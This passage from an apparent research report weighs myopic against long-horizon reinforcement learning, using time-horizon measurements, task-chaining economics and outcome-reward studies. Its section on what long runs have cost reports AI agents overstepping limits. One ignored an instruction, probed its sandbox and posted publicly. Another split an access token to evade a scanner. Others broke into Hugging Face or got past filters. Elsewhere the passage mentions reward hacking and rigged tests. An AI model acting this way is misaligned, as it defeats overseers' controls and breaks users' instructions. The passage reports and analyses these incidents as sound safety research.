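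Mazeika and colleagues used the prices and hours that the freelancers reported, which allow a rough estimate of how work divides by project length. Half of the 240 projects took 11.5 hours or less, so the shorter half accounts for at most 120 × 11.5 = 1,380 of the roughly 6,900 hours, or 20%. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, so the cheaper half accounts for at most $24,000 of about $144,000, or 17%. If the agents succeed mainly on cheap projects, a score of 15.8% of projects could mean a much smaller share of the money.

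No published estimate of this kind seems to exist for work as a whole. The freelance figures can't substitute for one, because employees' projects may be longer than freelancers' and a 100-hour project may still consist mostly of half-hour jobs.

### How success falls with length

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation estimates a model's time horizon by testing it on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled people to do the same task, and it averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts.) A model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length. If the curve depends on the logarithm of the length, it has the form

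$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

The two horizons can be far apart. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. These values imply a $\beta$ of about 0.53, so the curve predicts 66% success on four-hour tasks and 58% on eight-hour tasks. METR corrected a calculation error the following month, so the present values differ somewhat. A company could have given this model tasks of nearly two working days if it could easily discard failures, but only one-hour tasks if it needed four successes out of five.

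A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The latest model METR added to its published chart, in May 2026, is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, but METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set, but a strong model's 50% point can still lie beyond most of the data, so METR has to extend the curve. With the $\beta$ above, a model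 that solves 54% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours, compared with about 14.5 hours at 58% and about 20 hours at 62%. A few lucky or unlucky runs on the longest tasks can therefore move the result by many hours.

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) looked for the same decline in ordinary use. They had Claude read anonymised records from November 2025, estimate how long each task would have taken a person working alone, and judge whether the task succeeded. For requests sent by other companies' software, success fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat conversations, success fell much more slowly, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

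Appel and colleagues suggest that people in a chat break a long task into smaller steps and correct the model after each turn. The software requests had only one turn. If that is the main reason for the difference, having a person keep track of the task lets the same models handle tasks about five times as long. But the 19 hours is an extrapolation, and people may avoid using chat for tasks they expect to fail, which would make the models look better than they are.

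Users have since begun to rely on the model to keep more of a task on track, at least in small jobs. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median chat used to produce a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session for the same task contains a single instruction from a person.

### What a time horizon reveals about coherence

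METR tries to exclude tasks that split easily into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical example of a longer task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. A model with a long horizon on such tasks must have some coherence.

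If Opus 4.6 had an independent one-in-five chance of ruining the task in each hour of work, its success rate at 14.5 hours would be 0.8 to the power of 14.5, or about 4%. Its measured rate was 50%. The model may notice and repair many of its mistakes, which would be real coherence. Or its failures may come mostly from tasks it lacks the knowledge to do at all, like the third of tasks on which GPT-5 failed every time. The published success curves don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters for short-horizon training because training on distant results should help a model recover from its mistakes, while many other kinds of training could supply missing knowledge.

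Human hours are also a poor guide to how many steps an agent takes. METR notes that agents often write code in one go that a person would write in several rounds. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ran its own version of GDPval. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. The tasks take a professional most of a day, but all three models needed fewer turns than the 64 of a typical software repair in training. Astra took the fewest turns but scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it would win about 44% of direct comparisons between the two.

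METR's tasks leave out work that is more like the consultant's thread. Its human testers know little about a task before they start, like new employees or outside contractors. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of work that someone familiar with the project could do. Most of the tasks are also scored automatically. In METR's research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on the automatic score. An agent with a 16-hour horizon may still be unable to do an employee's work for a morning if that work depends on an earlier conversation with a customer.

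### When steps are worth more together

Economists have usually modelled a job as a list of separate tasks, each of which goes to whichever does it more cheaply, the person or the machine. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model it as a sequence of steps that all have to succeed. A person can do a step by hand, or have an AI system do it and check the output, repeating this until the output is right. If the system does several neighbouring steps in a row, the person checks only the last one. The expected human time for such a chain, from step $\ell$ to step $r$, is

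$$\frac{t_r}{q_\ell \times q_{\ell+1} \times \dots \times q_r}$$

where $t_r$ is the time needed to instruct the system and check one attempt at the last step, and each $q$ is the chance that the system gets that step right. The table gives their example, with the times in minutes for convenience.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, with checking | Chance that AI succeeds | AI until it succeeds |
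|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and leave the third to AI, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain, it succeeds only 26% of the time, but each attempt takes only four minutes of the person's time, to check the result at the end. The expected total is 4 / 0.257 = 15.6 minutes, less than half as long, even though the person is better at two of the three steps.

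The order of steps also matters. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that are fairly easy for AI (each takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 to check, with 70% success) and two hard ones (6 by hand, 3.5 to check, 30% success). If easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest plan is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do them as a chain in 12.2 minutes (6 / 0.49) instead of 16, and the whole job takes 24.2 minutes.

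The benefits of better AI therefore come in jumps. Using AI for the chain of easy steps saves the company money once the success rate on each step passes 61%, whereas using it for an easy step alone saves money only above 75%. An improvement from 50% to 60% would save nothing. Demirer and colleagues think this may help explain why new technologies often seem to do little for productivity at first.

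To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined descriptions of jobs and business processes with records of what people use Claude for. The steps that AI does tend to be next to each other. AI is more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also does the adjacent steps. When the steps that AI could do are scattered through the work, it does fewer of them. A language model had to put the tasks in the job descriptions in order, but the result was the same for the business processes, whose order practitioners had written down. This evidence for the theory is suggestive, because adjacent steps could share some other feature that makes them suitable for AI.

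The theory gives a good reason to value long unsupervised stretches of work, but a weaker one to value long-horizon training. The saving comes from dropping the checks between steps, and several short-horizon workers could also pass work along without checks. These handoffs would lower the chance of success, since information gets lost between sessions, as it did in the Bun port. But in the three-step example, the chain's chance of success could fall from 26% to 11% before it stopped beating separate steps. A developer who wants a person to approve every step would lose the whole saving.

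The large savings also depend on the final check, which in the model takes the same time however long the chain is and catches every failure. If checking the three-step chain took more than about nine minutes instead of four, chaining would save nothing compared with separate steps. Checking a chart made from a few lines of data is quick. But checking a finished database may not reveal that its layout will cause trouble next year, and anyone who wants to be sure has to go back through the steps.

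Gans and Goldfarb reach a similar conclusion about the tasks that remain for people in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). In their theory, the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the result. The idea comes from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer and is named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas gives the example of a cook who follows most but not all of a recipe's steps in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

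Gans and Goldfarb add that when a machine takes over a task, the worker can spend more time on the others. Suppose a worker divides a day equally among three tasks, and the quality of each is the share of the day spent on it. The quality of the product is the three qualities multiplied together, 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.037. A machine that does one task with a quality of 0.2 is worse at it than the worker, but the worker now has half a day for each of the other two, so the product improves to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the machine's quality rises to 0.9, the machine should do two tasks while the worker spends the whole day on the third, which gives 0.81. Using the machine for all three would give only 0.73.

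A 1% improvement in the worker's remaining task is now worth over 20 times as much as before, because it multiplies 0.81 instead of 0.037. Gans and Goldfarb similarly find that partial automation can raise workers' pay by making the remaining bottlenecks more valuable. At the consultancy, the thread accounts for $800 of the $4,000 labour cost of each report, and it will account for all of the remaining labour cost once AI does the short jobs. The share of valuable work that needs coherence is therefore likely to grow as short tasks become cheap.

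### Short tasks or whole projects?

This evidence may mean that AI can already capture a lot of value through short tasks. Experts often can't fault a model's work on a day-long assignment, and half of the freelance projects take no more than a day and a half. Appel and colleagues found that Claude had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs. They multiplied the time saved on each task by how often Claude succeeded and estimated that AI could add 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth over the next decade. This would return growth to the rates of the late 1990s, and the estimate doesn't depend on AI completing whole projects.

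The other reading is that the larger value lies in whole projects, because their parts depend on one another. Appel and colleagues' estimated gain depends on how easily one task can replace another. They assume a moderate elasticity of substitution of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, where the slowest tasks hold back the rest, the gain falls to between 0.6 and 0.8 points. Without the adjustment for failures, the gain is between 0.7 and 0.9 points at an elasticity of 0.5, and between 2.2 and 2.6 at 1.5. Nobody knows the right value for the whole economy. A study that tracked GitHub developers from writing code to releasing software estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which favours this reading, at least in software.

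Better-paid work also seems to need more steering. Anthropic found that work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had about twice as much text and 1.5 times as many user turns as those about tasks from the lowest-paid third. The extra length may just reflect more complicated documents, but the comparison isn't evidence that people can leave an AI to do valuable work after one instruction.

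The readings disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about whether a person keeps the work coherent. If someone does, as the consultant did, short tasks cover most of the hours and much of the value, but people have to plan and review the work. If nobody does, almost all of the value depends on the AI system's own coherence. A developer who plans to keep people in charge can therefore accept a shorter horizon than one who wants to sell a replacement for the consultant.

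The evidence is most useful for horizons of hours and days. The average freelance project takes less than four working days and the longest more than 100 hours, so an agent trained on week-long episodes could learn from the final result of most projects. An agent limited to one-hour tasks would need somebody to plan nearly every project. Work that takes months is largely missing from these measurements, because researchers left out whatever depends on waiting for results, dealing with clients or knowing a company's history. To estimate its share, researchers could follow real projects and record how often an early decision forced people to redo later work, and how many hours the rework took.

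## What does the shift to long-horizon reinforcement learning since 2024 show?

Before 2024, developers usually finished training a chat assistant by rewarding single replies that people preferred. Since then, companies have increasingly rewarded results that a computer can check, at the end of much longer stretches of work. Because these companies compete on ability, the shift is some evidence that short-horizon training limits what models can do. It would be stronger evidence if the companies had not also changed the reward, the amount of computing and the underlying models at the same time.

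### From long answers to long runs

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. o1's score on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. OpenAI did not say what the training rewarded. People preferred an early version of o1 to the older GPT-4o by a large margin for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

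The AI company DeepSeek described its method in detail a few months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a version called R1-Zero, it started from a model trained only to predict text and rewarded two things equally, a correct final answer and the required format. A program compared each maths answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against test cases. Nothing rewarded the reasoning itself, but over 10,400 training updates the answers grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches.

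R1-Zero's training was myopic by the definition that Farquhar and colleagues use. The model wrote one answer and was rewarded immediately, so the whole answer counted as a single step, however long it was. A developer committed to a one-step horizon could have run the same training. R1-Zero shows that assigning credit back over thousands of tokens within a step is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that credit has to pass from one step to another.

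Agents with tools need many steps. Han and colleagues list open-web research, website navigation and software engineering among the recent uses of reinforcement learning for agents. In 2025, Golubev and colleagues trained their software agent on outcome reward. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) also used outcome reward to train two small open models in *Explore More, Drift Less*. One writes and runs code to operate AppWorld, a set of nine simulated everyday applications, and hidden tests check the final state of the applications. The other repairs real software.

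| Training run | What it rewarded | Longest work behind one reward | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | Not published | Not published | AIME: 12% (GPT-4o), 74% |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero (2025) | Correct final answer, right format | One answer of up to 65,536 tokens | AIME: 15.6%, 77.9% |
| Pu and colleagues, applications (2026) | All tests pass at the end | 50 turns | AppWorld: 32.4%, 83.2% |
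| Pu and colleagues, software (2026) | The repair passes the project's tests | 80 turns | SWE-bench Verified: 31.3%, 47.9% |

The o1 figures compare two models, whereas the other rows follow one model through training. The agent could take up to 100 turns per task for both AppWorld scores.

Training on single answers improved results in math, where a computer could check answers quickly, but did little for software engineering. R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, but on SWE-bench Verified it scored 43.2%, compared with 42.0%. DeepSeek explains that it had not applied reinforcement learning to software tasks on a large scale because the tests take a long time to run, which slows training.

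The longest runs on record come from models whose developers have disclosed the least about their training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI does not say what it rewarded in training or how long the episodes were.

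### Why companies gave up on labelling steps

A few years earlier, rewards for individual steps had looked promising. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on final answers was enough to get correct answers, and needed fewer labels than feedback on steps. Feedback on the steps helped to get correct reasoning as well. Their rule of thumb was to reward outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and to reward the process otherwise.

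In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained models to score solutions to maths problems. Some models learned from a label on every step, and others from a judgement of the whole solution. The models with step labels did significantly better, whether they learned from one solution per problem or from 200. Checking the final answer also rewards solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning, which step labels catch. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of ways to improve models after training, puts the gain at about 8% and notes that the labels took a lot of human work. According to *TextualVerifier* (2025), the step-label method reached 78.2% on a standard set of competition problems, the best result at the time.

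In those experiments, the scoring model judged solutions that another model had already written. DeepSeek considered using such a scoring model as the reward in training, where the model writing the solutions changes in response to the scores, but dropped the idea for several reasons. Nobody can say exactly where one step of general reasoning ends and the next begins. Automatic labels for intermediate steps may be poor, and people can't label enough of them by hand. A model in training also finds and exploits the scoring model's mistakes, and repeatedly retraining the scoring model takes more computing and complicates the training process. DeepSeek still found these models useful for picking the best of several answers, and it cautions that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

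R1-Zero's training used too many answers for people to label each step by hand. Each of its 10,400 updates used 512 answers, or about 5.3 million in total. If every answer had only ten steps and a person took 30 seconds to judge each step, the labels would take about 440,000 hours. Comparing the final answers with a list of solutions takes almost no work.

Labels are even harder to produce for agents. A step in maths is usually right or wrong, but nobody can tell immediately whether reading a particular file was a good move in a software repair. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers therefore have to estimate the value of an agent's action from how its runs eventually turn out. A scoring model trained this way learns from distant outcomes, so it brings back the long horizon, as other learned value estimates do. The paper instead proposes a program that checks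 each step, for example by testing whether the output is of the declared type. Such a check needs no labels and is hard to exploit, but it doesn't show whether the step was worth taking.

DeepSeek's objections also apply to the approval in MONA, because myopic training does nothing to prevent actions that fool the overseer immediately. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that models trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit systematic errors in those scores without reasoning any better. DeepSeek ran into the same problem with a learned model of people's preferences, and used it only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates in one stage of training because more updates could lead to reward hacking. A developer who replaces human overseers with an AI rater to save money may therefore have to stop training early and lose some capability as a result.

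This counts in favour of the companies' choice, but the reason is the quality of the supervision. A developer whose rater was accurate and hard to fool would not face the problem at any horizon.

### What outcome reward can do alone

Other researchers had found that outcome reward soon stops helping small models on long tasks, and had added rewards for partial progress, recordings of experts or libraries of reusable skills. Pu and colleagues thought the reward stopped helping because the model made too few attempts at each task.

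GRPO compares several runs of the same task, so it learns nothing from a task on which every run fails or every run succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs include at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 34% with eight runs and 81% with 32. Earlier groups used eight runs or fewer, and some left out the hardest tasks because they seemed to harm training. Pu and colleagues used 32 runs and kept the hard tasks.

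Their AppWorld agent received a reward of 1 if every test passed at the end of a run and 0 otherwise. It had no expert recordings to copy and no ratings of its individual steps. AppWorld has only 90 training tasks, so the agent attempted each one 2,880 times, for a total of about 259,000 runs. On a harder set of new tasks, some in applications it had never used, its success rate rose from 19.7% to 66.1%. In February 2026 it led the benchmark's public ranking.

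The researchers also retrained the agent with one setting changed at a time, though they never changed the horizon. With eight runs per task instead of 32, its score fell by 16.4 points, but this version also had only a quarter as much practice. Making two updates from each batch of runs, so that the second used runs from a slightly outdated version of the agent, lowered the score by 17.4 points. Rewarding the share of tests passed, instead of only complete success, lowered it by 1.8 points. That is about three of the 168 test tasks, and the researchers trained each version only once, so the difference could be chance. The agent also received the partial credit at the end of the run, so the comparison doesn't show what rewarding single steps would do.

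The agent trained with a limit of 50 turns per episode. Raising the limit to 100 in testing increased its score from 79.5% to 83.2% on the normal tasks and from 54.6% to 66.1% on the harder ones. The agent could use skills learned in shorter episodes in longer ones, at least up to twice the length.

The comparison with rival systems also gives a rough measure of how much a short horizon reduces performance. One rival, ESAT, started from the same base model, Qwen3-14B, but its developers trained it myopically, by having it imitate recordings from a teacher model without ever running AppWorld.

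| Version of Qwen3-14B | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.4% | 19.7% |
| Imitation of a teacher (ESAT) | 75.2% | 58.5% |
| Outcome reward (Pu and colleagues) | 83.2% | 66.1% |

Imitation produced about 84% as much gain as outcome reward on both sets of tasks. The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different training data and supporting software, and the teacher had probably learned from outcomes itself. It suggests that a company with a good teacher would lose about eight points on tasks of this length by using imitation instead of outcome reward.

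DeepSeek's experiments with smaller models support the same conclusion. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 updates of outcome training, while a model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 72.6%. DeepSeek adds that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Does adoption prove that myopia is expensive?

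Companies' adoption of long-horizon training is good evidence that short-horizon training does large harm to performance on long tasks only if they would have acted differently had the harm been small. Suppose a company would adopt long-horizon outcome training with a probability of 95% if the harm were large and 80% if it were small, because outcome reward has other attractions. Someone who first thought the two cases equally likely should then raise the probability that the harm is large from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%, after seeing the adoption. The 80% is a guess, but there are several reasons to think the true figure is high.

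The main alternative explanation for the shift is that checking outcomes is cheaper. A single test at the end can check a run of any length, while approval requires a judgement at every step. Training the AppWorld agent by approval would have taken up to 13 million ratings (259,000 runs of up to 50 turns each). At 10,000 tokens per rating and $1 per million tokens, they would cost about $130,000. A large company could afford that, but because the tests already existed, it would skip the ratings even if the two methods produced equally good agents.

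The shift to long-horizon reinforcement learning coincided with bigger models and more computing power. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the method worked only when the company moved to models of 32 to 671 billion. The base model for R1-Zero had also been trained on a great deal of maths and code, including some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. To rule out that influence, DeepSeek repeated the training on a 7-billion-parameter maths model released before o1. It scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. So outcome training works by itself, but much of the improvement since 2024 also needed better base models, which would have helped a short-horizon method too.

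Competition would lead companies to reject myopic training even if it lowered performance only slightly. They compete on benchmarks that score final results automatically, and outcome training optimises much the same thing. A company that expected MONA to lower its score by two points would have no reason to use it, since even Farquhar and colleagues advised against it for the systems of 2025. Companies' choice of method can therefore suggest which one they expected to score higher, but not by how much.

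DeepSeek's experience is some evidence on the other side. The company considered scoring intermediate steps and also tried a search in the style of AlphaGo, in which a learned value model guides each part of an answer. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game does, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model precise enough to improve the system round after round. This substitute for distant reward did fail, but it failed on problems with known answers, where a company has the least need for a judge. The work that most concerns this report, such as choosing a research question, has no answer key, so the companies' experience with maths and code is a poor guide to it.

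Few published experiments vary the horizon and hold everything else fixed. In the cleanest one, Wang and colleagues gave later actions almost no weight in training, and their system lost about 11 of its 74 points on a shopping task. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's answer limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates, and the score and average length both jumped. However, that was one training run, and the whole answer counted as a single step both before and after the change.

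Han and colleagues varied together how many steps ahead their credit method measures progress and how many steps of history it uses. On household tasks, success was 86.7% with one step each way, 96.9% with two, and 91.4% with three. All three versions still counted distant rewards, because the method estimates the value of every situation from the final results of other runs. The results therefore don't show that short horizons are enough.

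*Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied task length by giving agents Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. Agents could fill at most one cell per turn and earned a reward only for finishing the puzzle. The paper compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, which make small random changes to the whole model, run each changed copy, and shift the model towards the changes that scored well, without having to identify which turns deserved credit. The two methods did about equally well on the shorter puzzles, but with 15 empty cells, evolution strategies led by 12.5 percentage points, or four of the 32 test puzzles.

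The researchers' explanation is that the random error in an ordinary training update grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. If so, equally precise updates require about eight times as many runs on a 64-turn repair job as on an eight-turn one. Ordinary long-horizon training may therefore lose some of its lead over myopic training as tasks get longer, unless companies pay for more runs or find better methods.

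Except for R1-Zero, the models in these experiments were small by current standards. Nobody seems to have published a matched comparison of horizons for a model near the frontier. The companies that train such models have the computing power to run one but little reason to publish the result.

### What long runs have cost

Long-horizon models have also caused problems that benchmark scores don't measure. OpenAI reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but its long-running model often kept trying. In one case, the model had found a better way to train a small language model for a public contest. Its users had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions called for a public post on GitHub, and the model followed those. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox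 that isolated it from the internet, found one and published the result.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them while the program was running, so the whole token was never visible to the scanner. Each action could look harmless on its own, but the model wrote in its notes that it was evading the scanner. An overseer who read those notes before rating each action would probably have rejected the plan, so approval should work well in cases like this.

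OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can stop it until the user has looked. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious and interrupted too often, and each interruption took some of the user's time. Long-horizon agents therefore still take time to supervise, and a fair estimate of what is lost through short-horizon training has to subtract that time.

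Larger delays followed. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September the company again paused training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this to an agent that got past an internet filter during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic also paused its riskier training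 environments for several weeks that summer.

A short pause reduces capability only slightly. If the length of task that models can handle doubled every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave that length about 8% shorter than otherwise, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work. Shelving a model has a much larger effect, because customers get none of its extra ability until the company fixes or replaces it.

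It isn't clear how much the training horizon contributed to these incidents. OpenAI connects them with persistence over long runs, and training that credits early steps with a later success would encourage persistence. But OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them behaving as intended for longer. Forgetting is a lack of skill, and a myopic agent could forget too. It could also break a rule in a single step if the overseer failed to notice.

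### An experiment that would settle it

The fairest test would give two agents identical rewards and change only how far back those rewards are credited to earlier actions. Farquhar and colleagues ran this test on two-step tasks. Pu and colleagues' set-up would extend it to 50 steps, with four versions of the same base model.

| Version | Rewards | Credit for each action |
|---|---|---|
| A | Final tests | Everything to the end of the run |
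| B | Final tests and a rating of every step | Everything to the end of the run |
| C | Same as B | The present step only |
| D | Same as B | The next ten steps |

The gap between B and C would measure how much myopia reduces performance, because nothing else differs between them. Comparing A with B would show whether the ratings help or harm an agent that already learns from outcomes. If D performed nearly as well as B, a moderately short horizon would recover most of the loss. The rater should be a frozen model with no access to how a run ends, since ratings based on results would let C learn from long-term outcomes.

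The researchers would need far more test tasks than usual, because at success rates near 50%, two equally good agents can easily differ by six points on 500 tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point difference, they would need about 4,400 tasks for each version, or repeated attempts at fewer. They should also train each version at least three times, because a single training run can go unusually well or badly. Twelve runs the size of Pu and colleagues' would take about 3.1 million task attempts. At the assumed price of $130,000 per run, the ratings for versions B, C and D would cost about $1.2 million.

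They should then repeat the comparison on tasks of roughly 10, 50 and 200 turns and on at least three sizes of model. A gap of about three points between B and C at every length would suggest that companies chose outcome training mostly for convenience. A gap that grew from three points at 10 turns to 30 points at 200 turns would support the view that companies had good reason to avoid myopia. The trend across model sizes matters as much, because the question is about the largest models and an ordinary research group can train only small ones.

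The tests used to train the agents can't be the only measure, because version B might win by cheating, as the ordinary agent did in the DeepMind test-writing task. Reviewers who don't know which version produced a piece of work should also examine a sample for rigged tests and ignored instructions, and the researchers should count the time this takes.

Research without an answer key would need a separate trial. Experts could grade finished papers, as they did for Kirgis and colleagues, and the long-horizon agents would train on those grades. Each grade might take an expert several hours, so the trial could use perhaps a few thousand episodes, and outcome training would lose the quick checking that has helped it so much in maths and code.
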